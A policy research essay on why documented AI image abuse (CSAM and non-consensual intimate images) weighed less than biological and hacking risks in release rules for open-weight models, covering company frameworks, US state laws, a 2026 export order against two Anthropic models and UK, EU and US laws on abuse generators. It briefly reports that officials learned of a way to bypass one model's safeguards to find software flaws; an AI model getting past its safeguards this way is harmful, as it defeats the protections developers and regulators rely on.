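The harms that matter most in a release decision are those that can make a company delay or cancel the release. Zhang found that nearly all company policies include hacking and biological weapons among these harms. OpenAI's and Meta's policies are especially relevant because both companies have published the weights of language models. The first American state laws written for the most advanced models are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

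| Policy or law | Harms covered | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up its own improvement | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, and hacking | A catastrophic outcome that the model would make possible or significantly easier |
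| SB 53 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model without human oversight; a model evading control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; crimes by a model without meaningful human involvement | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |

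New York later amended its law to adopt a definition close to California's. Both laws mainly require large developers to publish how they manage these risks and to report serious incidents, and neither bans open release.

None of the four counts CSAM or NCII. OpenAI's framework shows the reason most clearly, because it lists five criteria for the risks it tracks: they must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either too sudden or too permanent to remedy. Image abuse is plausible and at least partly measurable, and victims cannot get back images that have spread. But OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and image abuse does not meet that definition.

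SB 53 excludes sexual deepfakes in several ways. The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, far more than Stable Diffusion needed. It covers a short list of dangerous conduct that does not include making sexual images. It also requires that the deaths, injuries or damage come from a single incident. The sexual deepfakes of children that UNICEF and its partners counted were separate acts by many people, so no number of them would count as a catastrophe under this definition.

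The law also contains its own version of marginal risk. It disregards information that a model provides if people could find something substantially similar in a public source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that an earlier open model would have given it. This partly avoids the accumulation problem, though only for the harms on the list.

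These companies and states did not ignore image abuse. OpenAI had built safeguards against sexual images into DALL-E 2 three years before it published this version of its framework, and states have separate criminal laws on abusive images. The policies and laws in the table were written for catastrophes, so they don't show everything the companies and states cared about. But they are the documents that bear most directly on the release of a language model. For example, OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss covered biology and hacking. Meta's policy is stricter on paper, since the company says it will not release a model it judges high-risk until it has reduced the danger.

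### The export order of June 2026

Nearly four years after Eshoo suggested export controls, the US government used them to force two of Anthropic's hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. Its stated reasons did not include sexual images or biological weapons.

Anthropic had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities and held it back from wide release. On 9 June 2026 it launched Fable 5, a public version with added safeguards. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop providing both models to any foreign national without a licence. His letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Because the order covered foreigners inside the US and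 Anthropic's foreign employees, the company switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account of the reason for the order. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model to find software flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all releases of advanced models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. iTnews also notes that the company had been in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, so the order may not be a reliable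 guide to how officials would treat other developers.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few specified countries but applied it to foreigners from every country, without explaining which military uses the models made possible. It is also doubtful that a company exports a model by answering a foreigner's question, since the user never receives the weights. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

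Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other models, including unrestricted open-weight models, had the same abilities. If so, the order had removed models that a company could monitor while equally capable models that nobody could monitor remained available.

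By late June, Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns well enough to bring the models back for some users, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) records that Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after the models had been offline for 18 days. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

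The order worked quickly only because Anthropic could switch the models off. An equivalent order against a published model would have left every existing copy in use. A developer of open weights could also try to invoke the export rules' exception for software that is already widely available. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still be useful after publication, but only at the right points. The most obvious time to apply controls to open weights is before release, when the government would have to act on a prediction about the harm.

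### Where the claim holds

Documented abuse counted for at least as much as feared biological attacks in the first arguments over open release. In 2022 and early 2023, sexual images were the main example of what could go wrong, and both Eshoo and the two senators used them to argue for more caution with other models. Analysts also considered the evidence of abuse at least as strong. Kapoor and colleagues gave their highest score to the study of CSAM, and NTIA accepted that open models had made this abuse worse.

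The claim is right about the rules that companies and states have since written for advanced language models. These rules set thresholds in deaths, injuries and dollars of damage, and list the ways a model might cause such harm. Biological weapons are on every list, and no amount of CSAM or NCII would meet any of the thresholds. Anyone arguing against release because of image abuse would have to appeal to other laws and policies.

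Biology was only one of the harms that took priority over image abuse. Both company policies list hacking alongside biological weapons, and concerns about hacking and foreign military intelligence led to the 2026 export order. These harms could all be sudden, very large and a threat to national security. But in 2024 the US government considered both biological harm and image abuse, and advised against restricting published weights for either.

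These documents are prominent and nearly all American, so they can't show how often people raised each harm in company meetings, hearings or the press. They are better evidence of what their authors were willing to act on. Eshoo asked for government controls because of images people were already making, while the later rules for language models take effect when a catastrophe is a prospect.

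## What measures were taken against AI image abuse?

Governments, websites and AI developers have acted against image abuse since 2023. They mostly targeted people who make or share the images, sites that host them and tools built for abuse, and seldom restricted the release of general image models.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technology behind fake intimate images into 11 categories, from training datasets and models to search engines, app stores and payment companies. It describes a patchwork of measures aimed at different parts of this system. When one image, model or app disappears, another soon replaces it.

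### Laws against images and abuse tools

| Law or proposal | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK offence on child sexual abuse image generators | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying one; up to five years in prison | Passed in 2026; not yet in force in July |
| UK offence on intimate image generators | Making, adapting or supplying one; up to three years in prison | In force since 29 June 2026 |
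| UK testing defence | Tests of AI models by approved organisations | Passed in 2026; not yet usable in November |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing NCII; websites must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | Law since May 2025 |
| EU directive on child sexual abuse, revised | Designing, adapting or supplying AI systems built specifically to make CSAM | Negotiators agreed on it in June 2026; formal adoption was to follow |
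| EU ban under its AI rules | AI systems that generate CSAM or NCII | Parliament approved it in June 2026; member governments also had to agree |

Making, possessing or sharing AI CSAM was already illegal in the UK, but possessing a model fine-tuned to produce it, such as an add-on file for generating images of a known victim, was not. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans any "thing" made or adapted for creating such images, including programs, services and information in electronic form, so it covers add-on files as well as websites. A site that unknowingly hosts such a file commits no offence if it removes the file promptly on finding out.

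On 6 February, a month after the surge of Grok images, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force the offences of creating an intimate fake of an adult without their consent and asking someone else to create one. The offence on intimate image generators followed in June. Unlike the offence on CSAM generators, it does not cover merely possessing the tool.

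American federal law is narrower than the law of England and Wales. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares the two and notes that the Take It Down Act punishes people who distribute NCII but not those who make or possess it. The IWF pointed out in March 2026 that no federal law explicitly criminalises CSAM generators. Prosecutors can bring charges over images that show a real child or are legally obscene, but someone who only trades the models is harder to prosecute.

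The EU's revised directive would make it a crime in every member state to design, adapt or supply an AI system built specifically to generate CSAM, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026). Negotiators reached a political agreement on 22 June (European Commission, *Commission welcomes political agreement on criminal law rules*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then had to adopt the text formally (EUbusiness, *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*).

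Six days before that agreement, the Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to ban AI systems that generate sexual abuse images or other non-consensual intimate content. Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) reports that the same vote delayed large parts of the EU's wider AI rules. Depending on its exact wording, the ban could go further than the directive, because it might cover general models with weak safeguards, which were not built specifically for abuse but may well generate abusive images.

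### Why testing for CSAM can be a crime

The obvious way to test whether a model can produce CSAM is to prompt it to do so. If the safeguards fail, the tester has made and now possesses an illegal image, and a good motive is no general defence. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), developers could not run such tests for this reason, which left the authorities removing images after people had already shared them.

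Researchers therefore test substitutes, such as adult nudity or harmless pictures of children. Creţu and colleagues used pictures of children wearing glasses. Mai and colleagues warn that results from substitutes may not apply to CSAM, because a model may represent it differently and offenders may customise models in other ways. A developer could release a model that passes every lawful test but still makes CSAM easily.

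The barrier is higher still for open-weight models, because a realistic test has to include fine-tuning. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by fine-tuning it for biology, but a developer who did the same for CSAM would be building a CSAM generator. Some testing does happen, as with FLUX.2, but those tests left out fine-tuning.

The UK, unlike the US, has a "technology testing defence", under which ministers can authorise organisations such as AI developers and the IWF to test models for CSAM, NCII and extreme pornography without committing an offence. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), an authorised organisation could also possess a CSAM generator to study what it can do. The defence depends on detailed regulations, which Parliament must approve under the procedure set out in the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*.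 Mai and colleagues reported in November 2026 that nobody could use the defence yet.

### Telling an abuse model from a general one

Many general image models can produce abusive images once someone has adapted them. A law against every model with that ability would cover Stable Diffusion and perhaps ordinary photo editors. Most lawmakers have instead targeted tools according to their purpose. Tennessee bans tools designed to create CSAM, and Texas bans AI systems developed or distributed with the sole intent of producing it. Read literally, the Texas law would not cover a tool whose maker also intended it for legal pornography. The UK offence covers things "made or adapted for use" in creating CSAM, and the government promises in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers".

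Purpose is easy to show when a seller advertises it. The factsheet mentions a webpage with links to models of 128 named victims. Purpose is much harder to show when police seize a laptop that holds an image generator but no prompts or pictures. Mai and colleagues examine several kinds of evidence, but they found no prosecutions under the generator laws in either jurisdiction, so no court has yet decided how much evidence is enough.

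Investigators can try to work out whether a particular picture was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the model handles that picture unusually well. Courts would need very few false matches, which current methods don't consistently achieve. The methods work better on small add-on files trained on a handful of images, and many abusive add-ons are trained this way. But investigators still need to know which image or person to look for.

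They can also examine a model without making it produce anything. In one method, researchers feed random noise through a model with the add-on file attached, record the activity inside the network, and train a classifier to recognise files specialised for CSAM. A hosting site could screen uploads this way without creating illegal images. However, such methods recognise a type of content rather than a particular person, so they would be much less useful to a woman who suspects a file was made to depict her.

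A third approach is to compare the adapted model with the original. If fine-tuning added an ability to make abusive images, that is some evidence of purpose. But abusers can also combine parts that each have ordinary uses, such as a general editing model and an add-on file that reproduces someone's face, to make a sexual fake of that person. The UK offence extends to things made for "facilitating" the creation of CSAM, which may help, but prosecutors would still have to show what each part was for.

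Minnesota's law avoids the question of intent by regulating what a service does. It prohibits the owner of a website or program from letting users "nudify" an identifiable person, unless doing so takes substantial technical or artistic skill. But nudifying relies on the same operations as ordinary photo editing. In an audit that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers tried to put a face into a nude image using 155 face-swapping services, and 70% allowed it. An app store that strictly enforced such a law would have to remove many apps that are not marketed as tools for abuse.

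The UK offence on intimate image generators, in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, applies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that a tool was made or supplied to create such images. The accused can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. A company therefore cannot rely only on its stated intentions, and has a reason to install safeguards. It is unclear which steps would count as reasonable for the developer of an open-weight model, since users can undo them.

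Another possibility is to treat the model itself as an illegal image. Guidance in both countries already treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image, so offenders can't evade the law by storing pictures in zip files. But a zip file contains a complete copy of each picture, and a model usually does not. Mai and colleagues cite an experiment on 350,000 of the most-repeated images in a model's training data, which found only 109 near copies. On that evidence, the case for treating a general model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an image is weak. It may be stronger for an add-on file trained on a few photographs, but little research exists on those.

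### Withdrawals and new rules at companies

LAION's leaders had known since at least 2021 that their datasets might contain CSAM, according to public chats described in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, but they withdrew LAION-5B only after the Stanford findings. Cleaning the dataset helps people who train new models on it, but it cannot change models already trained on the old version or copies people had already downloaded.

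Runway came closer to restricting a general model when it removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but the weights had already been public for almost two years. Thorn reported that the abuse continued afterwards, but that does not show whether it decreased.

In April 2024, companies including OpenAI, Meta, Stability AI and Civitai signed voluntary "safety by design" commitments organised by the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. They promised to remove CSAM from training data and to release models only after assessing the risks to children. Breaking the commitments carried no legal penalty, and the signatories faced the same legal barrier to testing as everyone else.

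Civitai tightened its rules in 2025 and banned models of real people. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) links Civitai's policy changes to the scrutiny it expected under the Take It Down Act. The company was also under financial pressure, and turned to cryptocurrency payments after its mainstream payment processor withdrew. Payment companies can influence a business like Civitai without a court order, but not people who share files for free. A ban on one site also achieves little once others have copied the files, as with the site that archives Civitai's models to get around its moderation.

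### What happened when a large site closed

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro provide the best measurement of the effect of such pressure. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. A week later the site Mr. Deepfakes shut down, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined whether people then posted fewer sexual deepfakes or moved to other sites.

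They collected weekly figures from November 2024 to September 2025 for 4chan and two large pornography sites, which they left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. For each section devoted to deepfakes or AI images, they built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other sections of the same site whose figures had closely matched that section's before the law passed. The synthetic control estimates what would have happened without the law.

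Activity rose above the estimate on all three sites. On the first, the deepfake section gained an average of 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected. On the second, posts labelled as AI-generated exceeded the estimate by 103 a week, although sections for other fakes and for celebrities showed no significant change. The third, a 4chan board for sexual requests, averaged roughly 10,300 posts a week and had about 3,300 more a week than expected. The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads there and found that 86% asked for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

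The evidence is strongest for the first site, where the section's rules ensure that nearly all the posts are fakes of real people. But the increase there began in March, before the House vote and as British rules on illegal content were taking effect. "AI-generated" posts on the second site can include invented adults. A cyber incident had taken 4chan offline for 11 days in April. The researchers also had only nine other boards for comparison, so a result this extreme would occur by chance about one time in ten.

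The study cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the closure, or show that the extra posts came from former Mr. Deepfakes users. It also ended before May 2026, when websites had to start complying with the 48-hour removal rule. It is good evidence that a new criminal law and the loss of one large site did not reduce activity on these three sites, but it provides little evidence of what strict enforcement could do.

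In February 2018 Reddit banned a forum with more than 90,000 subscribers where people swapped celebrities' faces into pornography. Ding and colleagues report that many members moved to Mr. Deepfakes, a site that launched about a week after the ban.

CSAM has not declined either. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures can't be used to judge the UK's new offence on CSAM generators, because it was not in force during those months. The count also depends on where analysts searched.

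### The dispute over duties before release

The IWF welcomed the UK's testing defence but argued in March 2026 that permitting testing "is not the same as requiring" it. It asked for a law requiring developers to test AI systems before release to ensure that nobody could adapt them to generate CSAM. Developers would also have to build in protections, moderate content and use lists of known CSAM to clean their training data. The IWF also asked the EU to treat the generation of CSAM as a systemic risk under the AI Act, a category that brings extra duties for developers of the most capable models (IWF).

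The main argument for a duty on developers is that action after release comes too late. Add-on files are small, run without an internet connection and pass easily between people, so removing them from one site does little. Criminal laws work only when police find the offender, who may never share an image. A duty on developers would apply to a few companies while they can still change the model. The idea is also popular. In a survey of 2,204 British adults, 82% wanted rules to make AI systems safe by design and 78% wanted companies to test for harms before release, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Those questions were about AI in general, and people might answer differently if asked whether to stop the release of open models.

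Developers can meet the duty to check training data against lists of known CSAM, as LAION showed, and still publish their models. Ensuring that nobody can adapt an open-weight model would be much harder, since fine-tuning defeated even the perfect filter that Creţu and colleagues simulated. Taken literally, the IWF's requirement would prohibit the open release of most capable image generators.

The main free expression objection to restricting such models is that most of what they produce is legal. In 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects wholly synthetic images unless they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child. Whether an image is obscene depends partly on local standards and artistic value, which a developer cannot build into a filter. A developer who had to prevent every illegal image would probably block a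 lot of lawful material too. The objection is weak when the image shows a real victim or classmate, but restricting a general model affects all of its users.

Compulsory testing could also burden open research. Under the UK's approach, only authorised organisations could lawfully run the tests, so a university group might need another body's approval to publish a model. Researchers need access to weights to develop detection methods such as the one that uses random noise. A less restrictive law could require developers to screen their data, have an authorised body test the model, and publish the results, without demanding proof that nobody could ever misuse the model.

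## Why did documented abuse count for less against language models?

Lawmakers passed several laws against AI image abuse in 2025 and 2026, so indifference can't explain why the rules for advanced language models leave it out. There are eight main explanations, and several could be true at once. Five concern the harms themselves: how severe they are, whether they come as text or images, when they arose, what the law already covered, and how easily developers can test for them. The other three concern the people arguing: who paid them, what companies stood to gain, and whether they took harm to women and girls seriously enough.

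### Severity

The people who write release rules mostly justify them by the severity of the harm. They want to prevent mass deaths, which image abuse does not cause. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives CSAM as its first example of how people misuse existing models. But it bases its case for withholding some future models on "extreme risks", meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. It cites an earlier definition that set the threshold at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

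If severity is the reason, we would expect other possible catastrophes to count before they happen too, and nearly every company policy does cover hacking as well as biological weapons. We would also expect officials to consider catastrophic risks that fall outside the limits they set. The 2024 report on open weights from NTIA, a US government agency, did this for biological design tools, which are specialised programs for designing things such as proteins or DNA sequences. Most of these tools were smaller than the report's minimum of 10 billion parameters, but its *Public Safety* chapter included capable tools "of any scale" in the discussion because they might help someone make a weapon.

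For image abuse, NTIA treated the same size limit as a reason restrictions might miss the problem. The difference is limited, though, because NTIA did not recommend restrictions for either harm.

The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* quantifies the severity argument. It estimates that releasing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only well-protected hosted models had that ability. Most of those expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people.

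The essay puts the added chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A 0.1% chance would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and it would take a chance of about 0.33% to reach 100,000. The essay calls its estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on the number of even slightly competent bioterrorists. But a reader who thought the 100,000 figure was ten times too high would still expect 10,000 deaths a year, and would probably give biological risk the most weight in any decision on release.

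Severity explains the content of the rules very well, but not why the people who wrote them measured severity in deaths, injuries and dollars, or why California measured it within a single incident. If they had counted victims over a year, the estimate by UNICEF and its partners that 1.2 million children had been depicted in sexual deepfakes would have looked very large. Explaining their choice of measure requires, in part, looking at the people involved.

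### Text and images

The documented abuse may also have counted for less because it consists of pictures and video, while language models write text. OpenAI had no reason to test whether gpt-oss could make sexual images, because that model produces only text. This seems to be more an unstated assumption than a position anyone defends, but it explains much of why assessments of text-only models leave out image abuse.

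Language models' inability to make images doesn't fully explain why image abuse counted for less against them. In 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley used sexual deepfakes as a warning about LLaMA, which could not make any. Image abuse also didn't always count against models that could make images. Seger and colleagues included Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 in their definition of a foundation model but still concentrated on catastrophes. OpenAI had sold access to image generators for years when it published its 2025 framework, which doesn't count image abuse either.

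Text can also be abusive. The senators' list of possible misuses of LLaMA included obscene material involving children, and sexual conversations with chatbots are among the AI-related reports that American companies send to NCMEC. Those reports are not broken down enough to show how common such conversations are, so nobody can compare their number with the IWF's counts of images. As more developers combine text and images in one model, the type of output will explain less of the difference in how people judge language models and image models.

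### Timing

By the time people were arguing about powerful language models, Stable Diffusion was on computers all over the world. Kapoor and colleagues considered this decisive in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, reasoning that people would go on misusing the image models already released even if future ones had robust safeguards.

A biological attack might still be preventable. Anthropic reported in 2023 that language models without safeguards probably gave only a little help to someone trying to misuse biology, but worried that the danger could become real within two to three years. Seger and colleagues quoted this forecast and stressed that a published model has no "undo" function. Anyone who believed both points had a strong reason to act on biological risks before the next releases, and much less reason to fight over models that were already public and couldn't be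 recalled.

This reasoning should have made people especially concerned about new kinds of image model. Convincing open video models first appeared in 2025 and could do things that Stable Diffusion could not, so restricting them before release might have made a difference. But that year's company policies and state laws still did not cover image abuse.

The response to biological design tools doesn't fit the timing explanation well either. Transformer reports that most of these tools are already open source and lack guardrails. Researchers have nevertheless become more concerned about them as AI agents learn to operate them, whereas people gave up on controlling Stable Diffusion after its release. Timing explains why few people tried to recall old image models, but not why new ones met so little resistance.

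### Existing law

CSAM was illegal long before anyone made it with AI, and police units, hotlines and hash lists already existed to deal with it. Kapoor and colleagues' test for marginal risk treats laws against distributing CSAM as an existing defence, as it does email filters that catch scams. Two months earlier, in the policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) had argued that some measures work better downstream of the model, which for an intimate image could mean at the site that hosts it. On this view, legislators could leave image abuse to the criminal law and keep release rules for dangers that no other rule addressed.

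If so, abuse with weaker legal protection should have counted for more in release decisions. NCII of adults is a good test, because the law against it was much weaker than the law against CSAM. The US Congress passed the Take It Down Act only in 2025, and the British offence of creating an intimate fake of an adult came into force only in February 2026. In the years before these laws, NCII counted for no more than CSAM in the rules for language models.

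Biological weapons are illegal too, as the charges against the three men in India show, so illegality alone can't distinguish the two harms. The difference may be that the law can do more after a deepfake than after a pandemic, which is a version of the severity explanation. A court can punish someone who makes a deepfake and a website can delete it, but convicting the person who started a pandemic would not bring back the dead.

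It also overstates how well the law on images works. In *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) describe enforcement as insufficient, costly and reactive, and say that victims often have to find the images themselves. They add that by the time Britain passed its Online Safety Act, abusers had already moved from face-swapping programs to diffusion models.

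### Lawful tests

OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if the company can measure it. Researchers can measure biological ability through substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory problems or practical work with a harmless virus. But a developer who tried to measure a model's ability to make CSAM would generally be committing a crime. OpenAI may therefore have included biological risk in the framework partly because researchers could measure it.

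This explanation fits CSAM much better than NCII. A developer could test whether a model undresses people by using photographs of consenting adults. Black Forest Labs had an outside firm test its image models for both kinds of abuse, so companies can get some evidence. Lawful substitutes also exist for CSAM, such as Creţu and colleagues' test with glasses, which Qiwei and colleagues recommend as inspiration for work on intimate images. But that study appeared only in December 2025, well after the main company policies.

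The order of events is a bigger problem for this explanation. People were already arguing from biological risk in 2023, when the experiments had no internet-only comparison group. Rishi Bommasani, one of Kapoor's co-authors, told Tech Brew in October 2024 (*Are open-source AI models worth the risk?*) that CSAM and NCII "stand alone for the most part" in having comprehensive evidence of marginal risk. Bommasani had seen nothing that materially strengthened the evidence on biology. If people had chosen which harm to argue about by how well it was measured, image abuse would have come first. The legal barrier helps explain why developers rarely test for CSAM before release, but not why they began with biology.

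### Who paid for the research

Some critics think documented abuse counted for less against language models because of who funded the research. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn traced the citations on biological risk in Seger and colleagues' paper. Many led to a single experiment in which students without advanced scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemics. The experiment had no comparison group using only a search engine. Other citations led to statements by Anthropic, which had not published the data behind them.

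1a3orn then looked at who had funded these organisations. The main donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. By 1a3orn's count, it had given:

- at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Seger worked;
- at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, which had also cited the student experiment;
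- about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two authors of that experiment worked;
- half a million dollars to Helena, a think tank linked to another of the cited documents.

1a3orn offered two explanations for this pattern. The foundation might have wanted to know whether open models were dangerous and, through an oversight, paid for experiments that could not settle the question. Or it might have wanted respectable research to cite in support of a ban it already favoured. 1a3orn thought the truth could also be somewhere in between.

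The foundation's money also reached government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that the foundation gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and supplied nearly all of its funding at the time. One of CSET's directors went to work for the federal government while Georgetown kept paying the director's salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

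Open Philanthropy announced that it was supporting 15 fellows in AI or biosecurity policy at federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Those in Congress could expect to help draft legislation. A similar programme at the Horizon Institute placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their views.

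In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy officer credits most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly out of public view. The officer's examples include the companies' own safety policies, which list biological weapons and leave out image abuse. A funder has reason to take credit for such work, but the claim that a small, organised group shaped these rules does come from an insider.

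1a3orn's post, *Propaganda or Science*, drew detailed comments, many from people it criticised. One of Seger's co-authors accepted that the post's criticism of the biological literature was valid. A SecureBio employee, who disclosed the foundation's funding, agreed that none of the studies showed that existing models increased the risk. The employee added that researchers in this field often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws passed on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in the reasoning they do publish.

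Other commenters objected that 1a3orn had treated a warning about future models as a claim about current ones. Seger and colleagues had said in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were too risky. A researcher who had spent a year and a half at another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could recall only one project that the foundation had asked for. Smith pointed out that the foundation had also funded research that concluded AI was not an important contributor to biological risk.

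Funding does not seem to have dictated the conclusions. If it had, the best-funded groups would have ignored image abuse and called for restrictions because of biological risks. CSET, which received far more funding than any group on 1a3orn's list, was among the first to report that Stable Diffusion was being used to make pornography of real people. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), which had 25 years of experience in biosecurity and hosted one of Open Philanthropy's fellows, advised the US government that export controls on biologically capable open models were not yet justified.

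The sums also don't show how unequal the resources were, because 1a3orn gave no figures for groups such as Thorn and the IWF, or for survivors' organisations. From the other side of the debate, the essay *Best practices already exist* calls the advocacy part of the AI governance field "comically small", about a hundredth the size of the movement that fought climate change. But a small group can still have a large influence when few other people are working on the same rules.

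Expertise may have mattered more than money. The Johns Hopkins centre employs specialists in medicine, law, economics and national security, who can respond when a government asks about models that might help someone make a weapon. Child protection groups know how offenders share images and how to get them removed. They have mostly asked for laws on images, abuse tools and websites, and have won several. Each side may have shaped the rules it knew most about, which would fit the record but is an inference from what each asked for.

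### What hosted developers stood to gain

Critics also accuse AI companies of encouraging talk of catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes several versions of this charge. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru thinks the story that AI is an existential threat is a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that such talk makes companies look concerned with safety and reduces pressure on them to deal with harms they already cause. Companies that sell access to hosted models have another motive, because restrictions on open weights would protect them from free competitors.

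Companies' behaviour suggests that this motive is not decisive. If it were, hosted developers would be campaigning for restrictions, but OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss and signed the industry letter in favour of open models. Its president, Greg Brockman, is a backer of Leading the Future, a network of political funds that campaigns against AI laws, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. Companies that publish weights would also be playing down biological risk, but Meta put biological weapons in its own release policy when it was one of the main publishers of open-weight models.

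Anthropic fits the charge best, because it sells hosted models, warns publicly about catastrophic misuse and did not sign the letter. But Amodei denies ever seeking a ban on open weights. Fears about misuse have also seriously harmed the company, since they led the US government to force two of its models offline for 18 days in June 2026.

Some biosecurity researchers receive money from AI developers. Scientific American reports that OpenAI committed $1 million to new biosecurity grants and that the Nuclear Threat Initiative received some of it, though it is unclear how much. A researcher who takes such a grant may hesitate to criticise the company. But the sum is tiny compared with what Open Philanthropy gave CSET, and arguments based on biological risk were already well established.

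The biggest difficulty with the commercial explanation is that citing image abuse would have served the same interest. In 2022 and 2023, any hosted developer that wanted to discredit open models could have pointed to Stable Diffusion, with far better evidence than anyone had on biology. A wish to hold back competitors explains why a company might emphasise some danger, but not why it would choose the one with weaker evidence.

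Companies may have given documented abuse less weight because strict rules on sexual images would also have applied to hosted image generators, as xAI discovered with Grok. By contrast, rules about catastrophes place little burden on a company until its models are powerful enough to cause one. No known document shows a company reasoning this way.

### Whose harm it was

The great majority of the victims are women and girls, and the people who decided what counted as a serious AI risk may have taken this abuse less seriously for that reason.

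The most systematic evidence of neglect comes from a paper that Qiwei and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They searched for technical papers from 2020 to 2025 on countering deepfakes, using terms such as "detection", "forensics" and "watermark", and found 965. They narrowed these to 379 that came from leading conferences or had more than 80 citations. From the 100 most cited, they removed papers on unrelated subjects, such as detecting tumours, and read the remaining 39 for any discussion of NCII.

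| Treatment of NCII | Papers |
|---|---|
| Never mentioned | 34 |
| Mentioned in passing | 5 |
| Addressed by the proposed method | 0 |

They explain the gap by distinguishing harm to the viewer from harm to the person shown. Most of the papers aimed to stop viewers from being deceived, for example by a fake political speech. A tool that labels an image as AI-generated helps with that, but does nothing for a woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude of her. Forums that share such images often label them as fake. Accurate labels can even make things worse for someone whose real intimate photograph has leaked, and who may be relying on people to doubt that it is real.

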